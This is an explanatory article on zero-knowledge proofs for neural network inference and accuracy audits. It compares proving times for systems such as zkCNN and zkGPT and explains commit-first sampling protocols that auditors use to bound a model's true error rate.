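Polyhedra, which develops the zkPyTorch compiler, reports the lowest proving time for VGG-16, at 2.2 seconds per picture on a single CPU core. According to noze, the zkPyTorch paper doesn't describe its experimental set-up, so readers can't tell whether 2.2 seconds is the time for one proof or an average over a batch. A batch average could be lower because the proofs can share the work of opening the commitment to the weights.

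| System | Time to prove VGG16 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| vCNN | 8 hours | Quad-core Intel i5 |
| zkCNN, preprint | 163 s | May 2021 |
| zkCNN, final version | 88.3 s | November 2021 |
| zkCNN, rerun | 67.0 s | 192 cores, by the *zkComposer* team |
| *zkComposer* | 20.6 s | Same machine, five parallel proofs |
| VerfCNN | 12.6 s | 6.7 times faster than zkCNN, according to its authors |
| zkPyTorch | 2.2 s | One core, developer's figure |

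Only the two runs on 192 cores are directly comparable. Throughput figures are also confusing when systems batch proofs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews hardware for such proofs and lists BatchZK, a GPU system that produces 9.52 machine-learning proofs per second. BatchZK works on many proofs at once, so each one takes much longer than a tenth of a second to finish.

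Estimates for networks that nobody has run with zkCNN are even weaker. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022), which presents a rival system, scales up zkCNN's published results to estimate that it would take at least 1,597 seconds on MobileNet v2, a compact network for ImageNet photographs. But *Artemis* counts 601.8 million operations for a MobileNet, slightly fewer than for the small VGG-16, so scaling by operations alone would give about 85 seconds. MobileNet could still be harder for zkCNN, because many of its kernels have a single weight per channel and zkCNN gains nothing from a small kernel.

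Later work has reduced proof size as well as proving time. Chen, Tang and Kang's *ZKTorch* (2025) merges many small proofs into one that is at least three times smaller than a zkCNN proof.

### Language models

The FFT protocol is of little use for language models, which consist mainly of matrix multiplications. Provers for these models kept zkCNN's practice of designing a sumcheck for each kind of operation instead of compiling the whole network into one general circuit. Xia and colleagues find that most provers for large language models chain sumchecks through the layers, as GKR does, and add a polynomial commitment for the weights.

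The non-linear steps have changed more. Language models use smooth functions such as GELU and softmax, which are harder than ReLU to express with additions and multiplications. Newer systems therefore put the valid pairs of inputs and outputs in a table, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table.

zkGPT proves the outputs of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. *zkComposer* tested it on a 192-core machine with a sequence of 64 tokens, or word fragments. Generating the response took 94.55 milliseconds and proving it took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. The proof needed 240 gigabytes of memory, and 532 gigabytes for a sequence of 256 tokens. Using more than 16 threads did not make proving faster, because the processor cores were waiting for data from memory. With one proof for each of GPT-2's 12 blocks, *zkComposer* reduced the proving time to 30.6 seconds,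 still more than 300 times as long as generating the response.

Other reported speeds for proving GPT-2 vary widely. *zkGPT* reports 21.8 seconds on a different server, for an input that Xia and colleagues infer was 32 tokens long. *ZKTorch* takes 599 seconds, and ZKML, an older general-purpose system, takes 3,601 seconds on the same machine. DeepProve, which proves a whole generated text at once, reaches 174 tokens per minute.

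Xia and colleagues ran zkLLM's public code on one of the 32 layers of a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters. Proving the layer took 33.6 seconds for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, 341 times as long as computing it, and 47.8 seconds for 2,048 tokens, 249 times as long. The zkLLM paper reports 803 seconds for all the layers of a 13-billion-parameter model processing a 2,048-token prompt once. A system that proves each new token separately has to repeat much of this work as the text grows, so DeepProve and some other recent systems prove the finished text instead.

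One company claims to have nearly closed the gap. In August 2026, Attestable reported proving 53 tokens per second, faster than most people read, for the 31-billion-parameter model Gemma 4 31B on a single H100 graphics processor. The company calls these alpha results. According to noze, the company's prover handles at most 16,000 tokens and requires the matrix multiplications to use integers. Attestable had not named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders repeat the test, so the only evidence for the system's speed and soundness was the company's own claim.

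## What does a proof of accuracy tell an auditor?

A company can use zkCNN to support a claim that its classifier is accurate without revealing the weights. The company runs the committed network on every picture in a public test set, compares the predictions with the public labels and proves how many match. *zkCNN* reports such a proof for VGG16 on 20 pictures in its published version and on 100 in the earlier preprint.

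An auditor who accepts the proof knows that the committed network got the claimed score on the test pictures. The proof does not show whether the network will score about as well on new pictures, or whether the same network is now being used to serve customers.

### Counting the correct answers

A prover can treat the whole test set as one large input. Twenty pictures, padded to 32, add five address bits to every table of intermediate values, and these bits hold the number of the picture. The equation for a fully connected layer then becomes

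ỹ(p, r) = Σ W̃(r, k) · h̃(p, k),

where p is a random point for the picture number. The point p mixes the pictures, so one sumcheck covers all of them. The equation contains only one set of weights, which means the company cannot bring in a better network for the difficult pictures. The weights also need only one commitment, but the bits for ReLU and pooling grow with the test set. At about 5.5 million bits per picture for the convolutional layers of VGG16, 20 pictures need about 110 million.

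Counting the correct answers takes one more check. The simple version here is not taken from zkCNN. For each picture, the prover supplies a bit c, which is 1 if the network was right. Let s be the score of the correct class and s′ the score of any other class. The prover shows that c is 0 or 1 and that c · (s − s′ − 1) is never negative, using the same bit comparison as for max pooling. Suppose the scores are 4, 9 and 2. If the second class is correct, the values of s − s′ − 1 are 4 and 6, so c can be 1. If the first class is correct, one value is 4 − 9 − 1 = −6, so c must be 0. The sum of the c's is the number of correct answers, and the verifier doesn't need to learn which pictures the network got wrong.

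Subtracting 1 rules out ties. Without it, a network whose weights are all zero would give every class the same score and count as right on every picture.

### Is this the model now in use?

After the audit, a proof attached to each answer can tie that answer to the audited network. Balbás and colleagues describe this for a bank's credit-scoring model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) adds that the auditor can sign the commitment after a successful audit. In the credit-scoring audit in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), the proof also refers to a public hash that fixes the list of approved inputs.

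Each proof covers one prediction, and an answer without a proof could come from any model. If proving every answer is impractical, an auditor could still buy answers as an ordinary customer and demand proofs afterwards. Suppose 5% of a company's answers differ from the committed network's because the company runs a cheaper network for some requests. If the auditor picks 100 answers at random, the chance that at least one has no valid proof is 99.4%. The check does not catch a cheaper network that gives the same label, because the company can later run the committed network and prove that label.

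### Will it do as well on new pictures?

Soundness applies to a fixed statement, which in an accuracy proof includes the test pictures. Luck and colleagues note that zkCNN has a security definition for predictions but none for its accuracy proof. A 2020 protocol for decision trees has a definition under which no prover can get a proof accepted if the committed tree's accuracy on the given dataset differs from the stated figure. A similar definition would make zkCNN's guarantee precise, but the guarantee would still cover only the test pictures in the statement.

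A company that knows the test set in advance can fit a model to it, pass the audit and then do badly on fresh data. Luck and colleagues say explicitly that this does not mean the proofs are broken. They reviewed nine auditing schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. zkCNN is one of the six because Liu and colleagues propose using it with public datasets. The group's earlier work already had this aim. In Texas A&M University's *Researchers develop new protocols to validate integrity of machine learning models* (2021), Zhang spoke of proving high accuracy "on public datasets".

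The problem can arise without bad intent. A company might have 100 candidate networks, each of which is right 90% of the time. On 20 pictures, each network has a 12% chance of a perfect score, so about a dozen may get one. If the company picks one of these, it can truthfully prove an accuracy of 100% on those pictures.

A proof that the company trained the network correctly does not solve the problem either, because the company chooses the training data. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) tries to certify generalisation relative to a committed training set. But it assumes the dataset is authenticated, and its threat model excludes companies that forge or freely choose their data.

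### Commit first, then sample, then prove

Luck and colleagues' remedy changes the order of events:

1. The company commits to its network and sends the commitment to the auditor.
2. The auditor draws n labelled examples at random from the population of interest and sends them to the company.
3. The company proves in zero knowledge that the committed network's error rate on these examples is below a threshold.

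The network cannot depend on the test examples, because the company fixed it before the auditor drew them. Each example is therefore an independent trial with the same chance of error, namely the network's true error rate. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how far the average of such trials can stray. The chance that the measured error rate differs from the true one by δ or more is at most

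2e^(−2nδ²).

Let t be the highest error rate the auditor considers acceptable. The auditor accepts a measured error rate of up to t + δ to allow for an unlucky sample. A network with a true error rate of t or less fails with probability at most 2e^(−2nδ²), and the same bound applies to the probability that a network with a true error rate above t + 2δ passes. Networks between these limits may pass or fail.

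Luck and colleagues give the example of 10,000 samples and δ = 0.02, which makes the exponent −8 and the bound about 0.07%. If the auditor wants an error rate of 5%, the company must prove at least 9,300 correct answers. An auditor who accepts can be confident that the true error rate is at most 9%. Halving δ to 0.01 takes four times as many samples, 40,000, for the same confidence.

According to Luck and colleagues, zkCNN can serve as the proof in the third step. Their security theorem requires knowledge soundness, which is stronger than soundness and means that a prover who convinces the verifier must know the secret weights. Formally, an efficient procedure called an extractor can recover the weights from any successful prover. With a suitable commitment scheme, zkCNN has this property.

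The theorem needs an extractor because opening a practical commitment in two ways is infeasible but not impossible. In Luck and colleagues' argument, the extractor recovers a network from the prover on one random test set. It then rewinds the prover to the moment after the commitment and tries fresh test sets until it recovers a network again. If the two networks differ, the prover has opened one commitment in two ways, which should be infeasible. If they are the same, the network did not depend on the fresh test set, and the sampling bound applies. The auditor's total risk of accepting a bad network is roughly the proof system's error plus the sampling error. The proof system's error is negligible for a system like zkCNN, so nearly all the risk comes from sampling.

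The bound covers a single attempt. If a company can commit to another network and try again after each failure, its chance of passing grows. If each bad network has a 0.07% chance of passing, the chance that at least one in a hundred passes could be almost 7%. Auditors should therefore record failed attempts as well as check the final certificate.

The guarantee also covers only the population the auditor samples from. A network tested on clear daytime photographs may fail on blurred ones taken at night. Wrong labels in the sample also distort the measured error.

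### How many pictures are enough?

If the 20 pictures in the published zkCNN result were fresh and the network got all of them right, an auditor could conclude with 95% confidence only that its accuracy is at least about 86%. A network with an accuracy of 86% gets 20 out of 20 about once in 20 tries, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. With one mistake, the lower bound drops to 78%. A perfect score on the preprint's 100 pictures would raise it to about 97%.

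For a large sample, making 10,000 separate proofs one after another at 88.3 seconds each would take about ten days. The proofs would fill 3.4 gigabytes, and the auditor could check them in about ten minutes. At the 12.6 seconds per proof that Qu and colleagues report for VerfCNN, proving would take 35 hours. Using several machines or a batch proof would shorten this further.

The auditor can also save time by calculating error probabilities directly from the binomial distribution instead of using Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any error rate but is loose when errors are rare. In the example with limits of 5% and 9%, the direct calculation gives each kind of wrong decision a probability of at most 0.1% with about 2,000 pictures. At 88.3 seconds per picture, this takes two days instead of ten.

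The sampling guarantee would not apply if a zkCNN audit of VGG16 used the obvious choice of data, the standard CIFAR-10 test set, because its 10,000 pictures have been public for years.

### Keeping test data fresh

The company sees the pictures during the audit, so the auditor cannot reuse them and get the same guarantee. Luck and colleagues list three alternatives: auditors can keep collecting new data, test continuously on customers' queries, or use secure multiparty computation, which lets parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Collecting new data is the simplest, but someone has to label thousands of pictures for every audit.

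*pvCNN* (Weng, Weng et al., 2022) presents a protocol that lets a CNN developer convince a user of a network's performance on private test data held by several testers. The protocol combines zero-knowledge proofs with homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted numbers, and with collaborative inference, in which different parties run different parts of the network. Hidden test pictures could in principle be reused in several audits, but every published score reveals a little about them, and a developer who submits many networks can learn from the scores.

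*Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, the 2022 paper by Daniel Kang and colleagues, adds financial deposits to the protocol. The provider commits to its model and the client commits to a test set, then both place a deposit in escrow. The client reveals the test set, and the provider has to prove that the committed model reaches the promised accuracy. The client pays for the service if the provider succeeds, but the provider loses its deposit if it cannot or will not produce the proof. This gives the provider a reason not to abandon a bad result and start again.

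Luck and colleagues find that this protocol, which predates their template by four years, puts events in the right order. It lacks only a formal statement about accuracy beyond the test set. If the client samples at random from the right population, the bound above should provide most of that statement.

### What stays public, and what accuracy leaves out

zkCNN hides the weights but not the architecture, which may have taken the company a long time to work out. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks*, present a scheme that hides it. Proof systems often describe a computation as a list of equations in which the product of two weighted sums equals a third. Guo and colleagues generalise this format so that the prover can commit to the architecture as well, and they add a proof that the committed architecture is valid.

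For a batch of 64 predictions with VGG16, their prover is 2.3 times faster than zkCNN and only 30% slower than the matrix method of Balbás and colleagues, so hiding the architecture adds little to the proving time. But it prevents a customer who pays for a 16-layer network from checking that the proof is about one. Even with a public architecture, many of the weights could be zero, so the test result is still better evidence of quality.

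Average accuracy can also hide poor results for some groups of people. The commit-first order works for fairness tests too. Luck and colleagues apply it to demographic parity, the difference between two groups in the share of positive predictions. The error bound becomes 4e^(−2mδ²), where m is the number of samples from the smaller group, and the gap is guaranteed to be at most t + 4δ. Keeping the bound at 0.1% with δ = 0.02 takes about 10,400 samples from each group, and finding that many people from a rare group may be harder than producing the proof.

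Random test pictures also reveal little about how a network behaves when someone alters a picture on purpose. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system that proves local robustness, which means that no small change to a given input changes the network's answer. PANDA can prove this in five minutes for a secret network with more than 2.9 million parameters, and verification takes ten seconds. This guarantee, too, covers only the inputs that the auditor chooses and small changes to them.

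Auditors often think of new questions after the first audit. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that lets auditors ask them. The provider commits to its training data and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that data. Auditors can later request the result of any function of the committed data and weights, along with a proof that the provider computed it correctly.

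### Readiness for AI governance

Regulators cannot yet get such proofs from the large AI providers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon do not offer zero-knowledge proofs of inference. It rates the mechanism "Requires R&D", the third of four levels of readiness, meaning that the basic research exists but key components are missing. This level corresponds to a timeline of roughly five to ten years. The main obstacle is the time and computing power needed to make proofs for the largest models.

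The rating applies to commercial services built on very large models, so it is weak evidence about image classifiers the size of VGG16, which provers can already handle in seconds or minutes. The years are part of the level's definition, not a separate forecast for these proofs. Ansari also relied on providers' documentation from May 2026, before Attestable announced its results for a 31-billion-parameter language model.

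Trusted execution environments are closer to practical use, which Ansari estimates is two to three years away. A protected area of a chip runs the model and signs a statement about what it ran. The auditor has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences against tampering, whereas a zero-knowledge proof depends only on mathematics and standard cryptographic assumptions.

Ansari found that providers already offer tools that report how a model scored in an evaluation, but none of these tools signs the results cryptographically. Anyone who relies on such a report has to trust whoever ran the evaluation. Ansari rates cryptographically verifiable evaluation results "Requires R&D", the same rating as proofs of inference.
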